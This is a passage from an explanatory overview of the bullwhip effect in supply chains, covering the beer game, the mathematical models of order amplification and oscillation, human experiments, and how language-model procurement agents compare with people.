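# Instability when many autonomous procurement agents interact across a supply chain

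## How orders move up a supply chain, and what can place them

A supply chain is the line of firms through which a product passes on its way to a customer. Orders travel in the opposite direction. Much of the research uses a simple version with four firms, in which a retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Each level is a tier, and "upstream" means towards the factory. Every week, someone at each tier has to decide how much to order from the tier above.

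Orders can be placed by a procurement agent, a program that decides by itself how much to order and when. Firms already automate a good deal of routine ordering, and the newest agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Human managers tend to turn small changes in demand into large swings in orders, and Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that they do so even without the usual operational reasons. If agents behave the same way, a supply chain that runs on them could swing between shortages and excess stock without anyone intending it.

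The retailer sees what customers buy, but the wholesaler sees only the retailer's orders, and the factory learns about customer demand through the decisions of three other firms. When the retailer orders ten extra cases, the wholesaler cannot tell whether customers are buying more, the retailer is refilling a shelf, or someone has made a mistake.

Time makes this worse. The lead time is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. During that delay the goods are in the firm's supply line, which is everything it has ordered and not yet received. A firm with too little stock to fill the orders that have arrived has a stockout, and the orders it still owes are its backlog. Putting these together gives the inventory position:

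inventory position = stock on hand + supply line − backlog

Under the standard textbook rule, called order-up-to, a firm orders each period whatever brings its inventory position back to a target, or nothing if the position is already above it. The target has to cover demand while the firm waits for delivery, and a common choice is expected demand per period times (lead time + 1) (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*). A delivery leaves the inventory position unchanged because it only moves goods from the supply line to the shelf. Only new orders from the tier below lower the position, so as long as the target stays fixed, the firm passes on exactly the orders it receives.

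### The beer game

The standard test bed for studying how orders move up a supply chain is the beer game, a role-playing exercise in which four players each run one of the four tiers. *History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) traces it to conversations in 1956–57 between the MIT engineer Jay Forrester and managers at General Electric. Their appliance factory in Kentucky would work three shifts seven days a week, then lay off half its people two or three years later. The managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester simulated the factory by hand, using one notebook line for each simulated week, and found that the swings appeared even when market demand was constant.

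The rules have settled over the decades. iSixSigma's *The Beer Distribution Game*, a reprint of the instructions for people who lead the game, divides each simulated week into five steps:

1. Take in the beer that arrives this week, and move the shipments behind it one place closer.
2. Read the incoming order and ship it together with any backlog, as far as stock allows.
3. Record the stock or the backlog.
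4. Move the order slips one place along.
5. Decide how much to order, and place the order.

Only the last step involves a decision. The other four are bookkeeping.

In the current version, an order takes two weeks to travel up one tier and the beer takes two weeks to come back, so a tier waits at least four weeks, and longer if its supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks, one to start a batch and two to brew it. It has unlimited capacity and never runs short of raw materials. Each tier begins with 12 cases in stock and four cases at every stage of the supply line. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case of backlog costs $1.00. The players try to keep the team's total cost as low as possible, but they may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

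The only disturbance in the game is a change in customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays there. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the MIT study that turned the game into a research tool, used this single step instead of a more realistic pattern with seasonal and random variation because it simplifies the analysis. Customer demand never falls, so any later boom and bust must come from the chain itself. Players are told the game lasts 50 weeks, but the leader stops it at about week 36 so that nobody runs down stock in preparation for the end.

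### One retailer, week by week

A worked example shows how a single tier can go wrong. The retailer has a lead time of exactly four weeks, and the wholesaler always ships in full. Two agents take turns placing the retailer's orders. Both aim to keep 12 cases on the shelf and expect next week's demand to equal this week's.

The first agent ignores its supply line, the orders it has placed but not yet received. Each week it orders what customers just bought, plus the number of cases by which its stock falls short of 12. The second agent counts its supply line and uses the order-up-to rule. Its target is 12 cases plus four weeks of demand, which is 28 cases before the step in demand and 44 after it. Negative stock in the table is backlog.

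| Week | Demand | Forgetful agent: arrivals | Forgetful agent: stock | Forgetful agent: order | Counting agent: stock | Counting agent: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 24 | −4 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
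| 11 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 13 | 8 | 20 | 48 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 14 | 8 | 12 | 52 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

For the first four weeks after the step, neither agent can affect the stock level, because everything that arrives was ordered before demand rose. Four cases arrive each week while demand is eight, so stock falls by 16 cases, from 12 to a backlog of four.

The counting agent orders those 16 cases once, in week 5, on top of the eight that customers bought. From then on it orders eight a week, and when the large delivery arrives in week 9, the shelf is back at 12. The forgetful agent orders four extra cases in week 5. In week 6 the shelf is eight short, so it orders eight extra, although four of those are already on their way. It orders 12 extra in week 7 and 16 in week 8, and keeps ordering extra until the deliveries catch up. By week 10 it has ordered 56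 extra cases to fill a gap of 16.

Then everything the agent ordered arrives. Stock climbs to 52 cases, and the agent orders nothing from week 11 to week 18. By the time stock drops below 12 cases, no deliveries are on the way, so the agent begins a second surge of orders. This one peaks at 32 cases, higher than the first, even though customers have bought eight cases a week throughout. Over weeks 5 to 14, the forgetful agent runs up $92 in costs and the counting agent $46.

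Sterman compares a player who ignores earlier orders to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. One player in the experiments, who ran a factory, ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week and took no account of beer already on order. The distributor's orders to that factory rose from 4 to 20 cases, and the player's own orders rose from 4 to 50. Sterman also searched by computer for the cheapest settings of an ordering rule of this general type. The best settings counted all the beer on order, made up the whole shortfall every week, and aimed for a total of 28 cases in stock and on order (20 at the factory).

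### Amplification, oscillation, stockouts and cascades

The bullwhip effect is the growth in order variability from each tier to the next one upstream. The usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a tier's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Over the first 18 weeks of the example, the ratio is about 24 for the forgetful agent and about 6.4 for the counting agent. A third agent that counted its supply line but left its target at 28 after the step would pass on the demand it saw unchanged, so its ratio would be exactly one.

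Some studies, including the one by Long and colleagues, divide instead by the variance of orders from the tier below. Multiplying these tier-by-tier ratios gives the ratio against customer demand, so if four tiers each double the variance of the orders they receive, the variance at the factory is 16 times that of customer demand. A ratio of two can therefore describe a mild problem or a serious one, depending on the denominator. The ratio against customer demand is also undefined when demand is constant, because its variance is then zero.

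People often use "bullwhip" for any ordering problem, so it helps to distinguish four outcomes. Two of them are amplification, which the ratio measures, and oscillation, which is repeated swinging at a single tier. Sterman reports oscillation separately, as a cycle length in weeks. The counting agent amplifies without oscillating, because it sends the wholesaler one large order and then settles, while the forgetful agent both amplifies and oscillates.

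The third agent does not amplify changes in demand at all, but it ends up with a permanent backlog of four cases because its target of 28 cannot cover four weeks at the new rate. Under the game's prices, this backlog is cheaper than holding 12 cases, at $4 a week against $6, but customers still have to wait. Steady orders therefore don't guarantee good service, and a study that reports only bullwhip ratios doesn't show whether anyone ran out of stock.

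A cascade is a failure at one firm that causes failures at firms it supplies or buys from. The example ruled this out because the retailer's wholesaler never ran short. Suppose instead that the wholesaler starts with the usual 12 cases and receives four a week. The forgetful retailer's first enlarged order, for 12 cases, leaves the wholesaler with four. The next, for 16, creates a backlog of eight. The retailer's deliveries now come late, so its own shortfall lasts longer and it orders still more. The beer game can show these effects but not a firm going bankrupt or a factory losing its materials, so its results provide little evidence about the worst cascades.

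### What can place the orders

Three kinds of procurement agent appear in the research. They differ in what they see and in what, if anything, they try to optimize.

The oldest type of procurement agent is the fixed rule, such as the order-up-to rule. It calculates each order from a formula, normally using the firm's own stock, supply line, backlog and incoming orders. It optimizes nothing while it runs, and its quality depends on the target and forecasting method that someone chose beforehand. A fixed rule is not necessarily a good one. Li (2000), in *Computerized Beer Distribution Game Management Flight Simulators*, describes a 1995 version of the beer game whose simulated players followed a formula fitted to real people's orders in order to reproduce human ordering, including its mistakes.

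The second kind is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many decisions in simulation and training shifts it towards those that earned a higher reward. The reward is usually the negative of cost. Because an order placed today causes costs weeks later, the designer has to decide which costs to attribute to each order. One scheme that Long and colleagues describe attributes to each order every cost from the week it is placed to the end of the game. The designer also has to decide whether to reward an agent for keeping its own tier's costs low or for keeping the whole chain's costs low. In either case, the finished agent may receive information only about its own stock, backlog, deliveries and incoming orders, so two policies with identical inputs can have been trained for different goals.

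A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and replies with a number. The prompt that Long and colleagues wrote gives the model a role, such as retailer, and the goal of minimizing its total supply chain costs. It lists the costs of stock and backlog, the delays, the current stock and backlog, the incoming order, the last order placed and the last delivery received. It also has a slot for the supply line. If that slot is empty, the model has little basis for working out what is already on its way, which is the information that distinguished the two agents in the table. The goal is only a sentence, and nothing guarantees that the model calculates anything to meet it. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so, unlike a fixed formula, they can produce different orders from the same prompt.

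The categories overlap. Long and colleagues also train a language model by reinforcement learning on simulated supply chains, which produces an agent of both the second and third kinds.

A firm that installs any of these will normally judge it by the firm's own stock, late deliveries and costs. By that standard the forgetful agent fails, and the firm could repair or replace it. The counting agent is a harder case. It made no mistake with its supply line, filled the gap only once, and kept costs at half the other agent's level. But in the week when customer demand doubled from four cases to eight, it ordered 24 cases from the wholesaler, six times the usual amount. The wholesaler's agent would have had to interpret that order without seeing customer demand. The question is whether separate agents, each doing its own job well, make the chain as a whole unstable.

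## Mathematical models: how sensible ordering rules amplify demand

The counting agent had a good reason to order 24 cases. Demand had doubled, so it needed more stock to cover the four weeks until delivery. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) based their theory of the bullwhip effect on such orders. Sterman had traced the effect to players' mistakes. Lee and colleagues instead assumed that every firm minimizes its own expected cost and makes no errors, and they proved that order variability still grows upstream.

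### Four causes that need no mistakes

The analysis starts with a firm that does not amplify demand. The firm does not use past demand to forecast future demand, its supplier can always deliver after a fixed lead time, and placing an order costs nothing beyond the price of the goods, which never changes. Under these four conditions, the cheapest policy is an order-up-to rule with a fixed target, which passes demand on unchanged. Dropping the conditions one at a time gives four causes of the bullwhip effect.

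If demand tends to persist, a firm should use past demand to forecast. A retailer that sees a surge then expects demand to stay above average, raises its target, and orders what it sold plus the increase in the target. Lee and colleagues modelled demand in which some fraction of any departure from the average carries over into the next period. For every positive fraction below one, the cheapest ordering rule has a bullwhip ratio above one, and the ratio rises with the lead time. If half of each departure carries over, their formula gives a ratio of about 2.6 when goods take two periods to arrive, and 1.75 even when delivery is immediate.

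Firms that pay for paperwork or a truck with each order will batch their purchases, ordering every few days instead of daily. Suppose 20 shops each sell 10 cases a day on average, with a standard deviation of three, and each orders once every five days. The variance of their combined daily sales is 180. If the shops take turns, four per day, the variance of the supplier's daily orders is also 180. If each shop's ordering day falls at random, the variance is 8,180. If all 20 order on the same day, it is about 160,000, or 890 times that of customer demand, because the supplier receives orders for about 1,000 cases on one day and none on the other four. Lee and colleagues report that this worst case is common. Many assembly plants ran their planning software on the same monthly cycle, and some manufacturers received more than 70% of the month's orders in its last week.

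Price changes give firms a reason to stockpile. When a supplier alternates between a normal price and a discount, the cheapest policy has a high target stock level for discount periods and a low one for the rest. In an example from the paper, customers' buying patterns stay the same, but the retailer stocks up to 100 units at the discount, orders nothing until stock falls below 30, and then tops up to 30 each period until the next discount.

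The remaining cause is rationing. If a manufacturer runs short and divides its output in proportion to orders, each retailer has a reason to order more than it needs.

The beer game leaves out most of this list. Orders carry no fixed cost, there are no discounts, and each supplier has only one customer, so nobody competes for a share of scarce stock. Forecasting remains, and Lee and colleagues suggest it may explain part of the bullwhip effect in the game. Players don't know the demand pattern, so they have good reason to treat a large order as a sign of demand. Lee and colleagues, who had played the game themselves, agreed that players also forget what they have already ordered.

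If the bullwhip effect comes from mistakes, better decision-makers should reduce it, including procurement agents that always account for orders placed but not yet received. If it comes from sensible responses to delays, prices and other firms' orders, even a flawless agent will respond the same way. Lee and colleagues therefore advise companies to change the arrangements between firms instead of training individuals.

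### How much one tier amplifies

*The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, calculates the size of the forecasting effect for methods that firms commonly use. One of these is exponential smoothing, in which the firm moves its forecast towards the latest demand figure each period by a fraction of the gap between them. This fraction is the smoothing weight, b. If b is zero, the forecast never changes, and if b is one, the firm expects next period's demand to equal this period's. In practice b is usually 0.3 or less.

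The firm follows an order-up-to rule with a target of *a* periods of forecast demand. In the textbook version, *a* is the lead time plus one. Some firms add about a week as a safety margin, as did a large American retail company that Chen and colleagues had worked with.

Let D be the latest demand and F the forecast the firm held before seeing it. The new forecast is F + b(D − F), so the target rises by ab(D − F). The firm has to replace what it sold and also cover the rise in its target:

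order = D + ab(D − F) = (1 + ab)D − abF

Suppose a = 3 and b = 0.2, and the retailer expected to sell 100 cases but sold 110. Its forecast rises to 102 and its target rises from 300 to 306. It therefore orders 116 cases, which is 16 more than the wholesaler expected, even though the retailer sold only 10 more than it had forecast.

To get the variance, assume that demand is independent from one period to the next, with a constant average and variance V. The old forecast F depends only on earlier demand, so D and F are independent and their variances add:

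Var(order) = (1 + ab)²V + (ab)²Var(F)

The variance of the forecast settles at bV/(2 − b). Putting this in, dividing by V and collecting terms gives the gain of one tier, which is its bullwhip ratio:

G = 1 + 2ab + 2a²b²/(2 − b)

For a = 3 and b = 0.2, the terms are 1, 1.2 and 0.4, so G is 2.6. The retailer's orders have 2.6 times the variance of customer demand, even though it counts its whole supply line and makes no arithmetic errors.

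The retailer is wrong, however, to revise its forecast. Demand in this calculation has a constant average, so every revision is a response to noise. A retailer that knew this would leave its target alone, but in practice firms rarely know it. Lee and colleagues' result applies to persistent demand, where revising the forecast is correct and orders still amplify changes in demand.

### From one tier to four

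If the wholesaler, distributor and factory use the same rule, each amplifies the orders it receives. The combined gain across the four stages is 2.6⁴, or about 46.

This figure is a lower bound because the retailer's orders, unlike customer demand, are not independent from week to week. After one unexpected sale, the retailer orders 1.6 extra cases. Its forecast is now slightly too high, so it trims the next order by 0.12 cases, the one after by about 0.10, and so on, until the cuts total the 0.6 cases it over-ordered. Slightly smaller orders therefore tend to follow large ones. Chen and colleagues show that such negative correlation increases the gain of a firm that uses exponential smoothing. With these settings, the gains of the four tiers are 2.60, 2.65, 2.69 and 2.70, and the variance of the factory's orders is about 50 times that of customer demand. Chen and colleagues also prove a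 lower bound that multiplies across tiers in the same way for chains in which every tier forecasts with a moving average, the plain average of the last few periods.

Safety stock can add to the figure. Many firms include in their target a margin based on the size of their recent forecast errors, so the margin changes as the errors do. The formula is exact only without this margin, but simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that the formula stays close to the true value when firms include one.

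The assumption that orders can be negative, as if a firm could return unwanted stock for free, works in the opposite direction. *The impact of forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, a working paper from Lancaster University, notes that earlier studies of forecasting all made this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that it made little difference to their results. That is plausible for a retailer with steady sales, but less so four tiers up. If the standard deviation of customer demand is 10% of its average, the standard deviation of the factory's orders is about 70% of the average under the formula, and with normally distributed demand roughly 8% of those orders would be negative. Real firms would order nothing in those weeks. The figure of 46 is a lower bound only where firms can return goods, or where demand is steady enough that orders stay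 above zero.

### Longer lead times and faster forecasts

The table shows one tier's gain for different targets and smoothing weights, with the lower bound for four identical tiers in brackets. A five-week target corresponds to the beer game's minimum lead time of four weeks.

| Target, in weeks of demand (a) | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 (4) | 2.0 (15) | 2.6 (47) |
| 3 | 1.7 (8) | 2.6 (46) | 3.8 (198) |
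| 5 | 2.3 (26) | 4.1 (286) | 6.6 (1,952) |

A longer lead time raises the gain because the firm multiplies every change in its forecast by more weeks. A more responsive forecast raises it because each surprise moves the forecast further. The gain depends mainly on the product ab, so a firm can offset an increase in one factor by reducing the other. If its target grows from three weeks of demand to five, it can keep its gain at roughly 2.6 by cutting its smoothing weight from 0.2 to 0.12.

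The counting agent from the worked example is an extreme case. Its smoothing weight b was one and its target moved by four weeks of demand, so a was four, and the formula gives a gain of 41. Its ratio in the example was only about 6.4 because customer demand changed just once. If demand had varied independently every week, the agent would have multiplied each variation by five in its orders to the wholesaler, then reversed most of it a week later.

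Slower forecasts take longer to catch up when demand rises permanently. With a weight of 0.2, a firm's forecast reflects about half the increase after three weeks. With a weight of 0.05, that takes about 14 weeks, and the firm's target is too low throughout, which makes stockouts more likely. When demand first jumps, the data don't show whether the jump will last, so no single weight is best for both temporary and lasting jumps.

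Equally accurate forecasting methods can amplify demand by different amounts. With independent demand, a nine-week moving average has the same forecast error as exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2. For a three-week target, however, the gain is 1.9 with the moving average and 2.6 with exponential smoothing, so the lower bounds over four tiers are about 13 and 46. Chen and colleagues also found that a firm's orders are more erratic if it looks for a trend in its sales, even when no trend exists. A firm that chooses a forecasting agent by accuracy alone could therefore pick the one that causes its suppliers more trouble.

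### When amplification vanishes

Setting b to zero fixes the target and reduces the gain to one, whatever the lead time. Copying each incoming order upstream also gives a gain of one, but a fixed target also corrects a wrong starting stock. Four tiers that all ordered in either way would pass customer demand to the factory unchanged.

A fixed target is a good policy if demand is stable and the firm knows its average, because the target can then be right from the beginning. If the average moves, the firm will have too much stock or too little, as happened to the agent in the worked example that kept its target at 28. The other three causes of amplification also have to be absent. A firm with a fixed target still amplifies demand if it orders in batches, unless the supplier's customers spread their orders evenly, and it has reason to abandon the target when prices change or supplies run short.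 Letting every tier see customer demand is not enough to remove amplification, because the tiers would still revise their targets.

### Oscillation and chaos

The gain formula describes amplification without oscillation. After a single surprise, the firm places one large order, follows it with ever smaller cuts, and then settles. Sterman (2015) makes the same distinction in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, arguing that stocks and delays are enough to produce amplification, while oscillation is avoidable and comes from the imperfect rules of thumb people use to place orders.

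The usual model of such a rule has two settings besides the forecast. Bosch Pagans, Strozzi and Zaldívar Comenges (2005), in *Beer Game Order Policy Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, set out the version that Thomsen, Mosekilde and Sterman used in 1992:

order = expected demand + s × [(desired stock − net stock) + w × (desired supply line − supply line)]

Net stock is stock minus backlog. If the formula gives a negative number, the order is zero. The stock correction, s, is the share of a stock shortfall that the firm tries to make up each week. The supply-line weight, w, is how heavily the firm weighs goods on order relative to goods on the shelf. Both agents in the worked example had s = 1, but the forgetful agent had w = 0 and the counting agent had w = 1.

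That retailer's order swings grow when its agent reacts strongly to low stock but pays little attention to what is already on the way. With a four-week lead time and a supplier that always delivers, an agent that ignores its supply line completely must make up less than about 45% of the shortfall each week for the swings to die away. Above that, each swing is larger than the last. An agent that tries to close the whole gap every week must give its supply line a weight of at least 0.38 to keep the swings from growing. The forgetful agent was far outside both limits, so its second surge of orders was bigger than its first.

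In the equations, swings outside these limits grow forever. A real firm cannot place a negative order, so orders stop falling at zero and the swings continue without dying out or growing forever. Mosekilde and Laugesen (2007), in *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model*, trace the model's stranger behaviour to this floor at zero and similar constraints. They found that the model can jump directly from a regular cycle to chaos, where movement follows fixed rules but never repeats, and tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome.

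Bosch Pagans and colleagues credit Mosekilde and Larsen's *Deterministic Chaos in the Beer Production-Distribution Model* (1988) with first demonstrating chaos in a version of the beer game. In *Coping with Complexity*, Mosekilde, Larsen and Sterman then fitted the ordering rule to the decisions of people who had run a simulated supply chain, and varied the rule's settings by computer. Some settings led to stable ordering, others to regular cycles, and others to chaos. The boundary between stable and unstable settings was a fractal, a shape that stays intricate at any magnification. In some regions, an arbitrarily small change in the settings could produce a different kind of behaviour. *Complex behaviour in a production–distribution model* also reports chaos at realistic settings, along with hyperchaos, in which small differences grow in more than one direction at once.

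Near such a boundary, a small adjustment to a procurement agent could turn a stable chain into an unstable one, so a trial of one ordering rule is weak evidence about a slightly different rule. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Chaos in the strict sense requires agents that keep the same settings for a long time, and a 36-week beer game is too short to distinguish chaos from oscillations that will eventually die out.

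Optimizing for cost can lead to fragile settings. Bosch Pagans and colleagues searched for the cheapest values of s and w over 60 weeks of the beer game, with backlog charged at four times the rate for stock. When all four tiers had to share the same settings, the search found a stock correction of 0.32 and a supply-line weight of only 0.02, at a total cost of €2,972.50. Small changes to these settings could alter the cost greatly. An earlier mathematical analysis had put the best weight at 0.6, in a more stable region. Their search method does not always find the true optimum, so the result reflects the method as much as the game. But tuning an agent by computer carries the same risk, because a search that compares settings only by cost does not screen out fragile ones.

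When each tier could have its own settings, the cost fell to €1,056, and the distributor's peak stock fell from about 100 cases to just over 20. Some improvement was to be expected because the search could adjust eight numbers instead of two. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that giving every tier the same settings can be a poor way to run a supply chain.

### Applying the models to AI agents

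The models show that orders amplify if every tier revises its target as the formula describes, whether a manager, a spreadsheet or a language model does the revising. Replacing people with agents that calculate perfectly would remove the errors behind the forgetful agent's surges, but not the effects of forecasting, batching, prices and rationing.

The models cannot predict how a particular AI agent will order. Unlike a fixed rule, a language-model agent has no settings that someone can look up, and it may react strongly to one week's stockout and ignore the next. The formulas also assign exactly one order to each history of demand, so they leave out the agent's own inconsistency, which Long and colleagues treat as a separate source of variability. A firm could estimate an agent's smoothing weight and supply-line weight from its past orders, as researchers have done with people, and compare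 them with the limits above. The estimates would hold only for the model, the prompt and the kind of demand that produced those orders.

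## Beer-game experiments with people

The ordering rule with a stock correction and a supply-line weight originally described how people order. Over four years, Sterman collected records of 48 beer games played by MIT students and company executives. Each player bet $1, and the team with the lowest cost won the pot. Players kept the records by hand, so Sterman checked them against a computer model and discarded the games with serious errors. That left 11 teams, or 44 players. The discarded games tended to have the highest costs, so the remaining sample slightly understates the players' costs. Sterman published the results in *Management Science* in 1989, and researchers still use them as a human benchmark for AI agents.

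The table gives averages over the 11 teams. The average team spent $2,028. Four tiers using the best settings Sterman could find for the ordering rule would have spent $204. A better ordering method might lower costs further, so the players spent at least about ten times as much as necessary.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
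| Week of peak order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Peak stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |

The bullwhip ratio at the factory was 45. Stock ran down at the retailer first and then at each tier in turn. Backlogs were usually worst between weeks 20 and 25. Then the delayed beer arrived, and stock peaked between weeks 25 and 30. The average cycle lasted 21 weeks, although customer demand had changed only once, in week 5.

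After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew orders surging to a peak of 12 to 40 cases and then collapsing. They blamed customers for swings that the team had produced, and few suggested that their own orders were the cause.

### The rule behind the orders

Sterman's version of the rule combines the desired stock and the desired supply line into one target:

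order = expected demand + s × (target − net stock − w × supply line)

Psychologists call this kind of reasoning anchoring and adjustment. The player starts from a number that is easy to find, in this case the orders they expect to receive, and adjusts it for whatever else seems to matter. Sterman estimated four settings for each player:

- The smoothing weight, which controls how quickly expected demand follows the latest orders, averaged 0.36. It was hard to estimate because many players received fairly steady orders.
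- The stock correction, s, averaged 0.26, so a typical player tried to make up about a quarter of the shortfall each week.
- The supply-line weight, w, averaged 0.34, which means that players counted only about a third of the beer they had already ordered.
- The target averaged 17 cases.

With these averages, ten more cases on the shelf reduce the next order by 2.6 cases, but ten more on order reduce it by only 0.9. The players' target was also too low. Sterman roughly estimates that they wanted about as much stock as they started with, plus eight cases on order. With a four-week lead time, they needed 16 on order even at the old demand of four cases a week.

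The rule accounted for 71% of the variation in the average player's orders. When Sterman simulated the games with each player's fitted settings, costs were about 5% lower than the players' own, because the simulation applied the rule consistently every week.

The limits in the previous section imply that a single tier with these average settings would settle down after a disturbance if its supplier always delivered. In the games, however, suppliers ran out of stock, which lengthened the delays, and many players' settings were far from the average. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. One of them ran a factory, made up 35% of the shortfall each week and counted everything on order. The distributor's orders to that factory climbed to 50 cases, but the factory's own orders rose only 85% as far, so a single careful tier can damp a swing that others have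 created.

### Amplification when players know the demand

Sterman's players did not know how customer demand would behave, so some of their overreaction could have been reasonable forecasting. Forecasting was the only one of Lee and colleagues' four causes still present in the game, and Croson and Donohue removed it. They told 44 business students, in 11 teams, that customers would order anything from zero to eight cases each week with equal probability, and left this written on the board throughout the game. The cheapest policy was therefore to order up to a fixed inventory target, which would not amplify changes in demand. Each student earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on the team's costs.

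The students still amplified demand. In 82% of comparisons between neighbouring tiers, the upstream player's orders varied more. Average order variance rose from 10.7 at the retailer to 58.0 at the factory, a factor of 5.4, compared with 5.5 in Sterman's games. The two games had different demand patterns, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that uncertainty about customers was not the main cause of the swings.

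Croson and Donohue also estimated how each student responded to stock and to goods on order. On average, an extra case in stock reduced the next order by 0.24 cases, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. Under an order-up-to rule, both reductions would be one case. All 44 students gave goods on order less weight than stock.

These results show that people amplify demand even when an experiment removes the four causes in Lee and colleagues' theory. They do not refute the theory, because real firms still face those causes. The students knew how customers would behave but were still uncertain about one another. The wholesaler had to guess what the retailer would do, and everyone except the factory had to guess whether a supplier would run out.

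### Guessing what the other players will do

Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, isolated this uncertainty by fixing customer demand at four cases a week. All 40 players knew this, passed a quiz on it and could see the figure on their screens. Every tier began with no stock, no backlog and four cases at each stage of the supply line. If everyone had ordered four cases a week, the team would have paid nothing.

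No team stayed close to that. Leaving out two teams with extreme orders, the median team cost was $9,151, and the factories' largest weekly orders averaged 215 cases. In 72% of instances, players ordered something other than four before anything had changed in their incoming orders, deliveries or stock, usually in the first week. Most of them ordered more. Several later explained that they knew four was best but did not trust their teammates to order it, so they wanted some spare stock. One factory player complained that teammates' orders "would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4".

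Croson and colleagues call this coordination risk, meaning that a group's result depends on everyone's decisions and nobody knows for certain what rule the others follow. Players who try to protect themselves against it can create the problem they fear. They can build up stock only by ordering extra, which pushes a supplier with no stock into backlog. The supplier responds by ordering more, and the swings begin if it loses track of what is already on the way.

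In a second version of the game, the experimenters publicly announced the lowest-cost ordering rule, so all players knew it and knew that the others did too. In another version, they announced no rule but gave each tier 12 cases of stock at the start.

| Version | Median standard deviation of orders | Median team cost | Median supply-line weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known demand | 15.7 | $9,151 | 0.08 |
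| Cheapest rule announced | 5.4 | $3,396 | 0.10 |
| 12 cases of starting stock | 3.8 | $1,890 | 0.24 |

Both changes made orders much steadier. The extra stock cost money to hold, but it prevented backlogs that would have cost far more. It might not save money for perishable or very valuable goods, which cost more to store. Players seem to have responded less aggressively to shortages, although the evidence for this is only marginally significant. Neither change significantly increased the share of the supply line that players counted.

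In the remaining version, each player had three automated partners and knew that all three would follow the cheapest rule. The median standard deviation of the players' orders was 1.7, compared with 3.9 for retailers in the original version. But 69% of players still ordered something other than four cases before anything had gone wrong, almost the same share as before. If mistrust were the only reason for those early orders, having predictable partners should have prevented most of them. Croson and colleagues speculate that an unconscious fear of being let down persists even with reliable partners. A simpler possibility is that people dislike having an empty shelf. Coordination risk explains part of the instability, but the experiments do not show how much.

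A procurement agent is in a similar position when it does not know the rules other firms' agents follow. Even an agent that calculates perfectly may have good reason to hold extra stock if its customers or suppliers might order erratically. The experiments suggest that firms could reduce the problem by telling one another how their agents order, but the experiments tested this only on people.

### Replications and extreme players

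All of these studies were small, with 40 or 44 players in each version of the game. *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) repeated experiments from ten prominent papers, including Croson and Donohue's. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) gives the results for the beer game, which 260 students played at the University of Texas at Dallas and 224 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The formal test was whether showing players one another's stock steadies orders, and this effect replicated only at Wisconsin. The results from the ordinary version of the game, without that information, also show how much people differ.

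| Players | Median order variance | Mean order variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original students | 17.3 | 32.6 |
| Dallas students | 20.5 | 8,434 |
| Wisconsin students | 30.9 | 1,148 |

The medians are fairly close, but the means differ greatly because a few players in the new samples placed enormous orders. Some Dallas students played from home, which might have made them less careful, but everyone at Wisconsin played in person. Enormous orders had also appeared earlier, in the constant-demand game, where one of the excluded wholesalers ordered 30,000 cases in a single week although the retailer on that team never ordered more than 36.

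How much steadier AI agents appear than people depends on whether means or medians are compared. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, compared four sets of language-model agents with the Dallas and Wisconsin students. Without shared stock information, the agents' mean order variances were between 29 and 58, much lower than the students'. Their medians were between 12 and 23, much closer to the students' medians, and one set of agents had a higher median than the Dallas students. The typical agent was therefore only somewhat steadier than the typical student, if at all, and the main difference was that the agents included no extreme players.

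Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar gap across nine of the ten replicated experiments. Language models often reproduced the direction of a human effect but not the spread of human responses.

Using an average player as the benchmark also hides the variation between players. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) compared language-model agents with Sterman's rule at his average settings. They describe it as a simple rule of the kind people follow, not an exact model of people in their supply chain. This benchmark is useful for judging typical behaviour, but it reveals little about the rare player who orders thousands of cases and could do the most damage to a real supplier.

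### Students and professionals

Most of the players in these experiments were students, and people who manage inventory for a living might do better. Croson and Donohue tried the known-demand game with 20 members of a professional association of logistics managers. They dropped one of the five teams because its distributor and factory had colluded. (It still had the worst result.)

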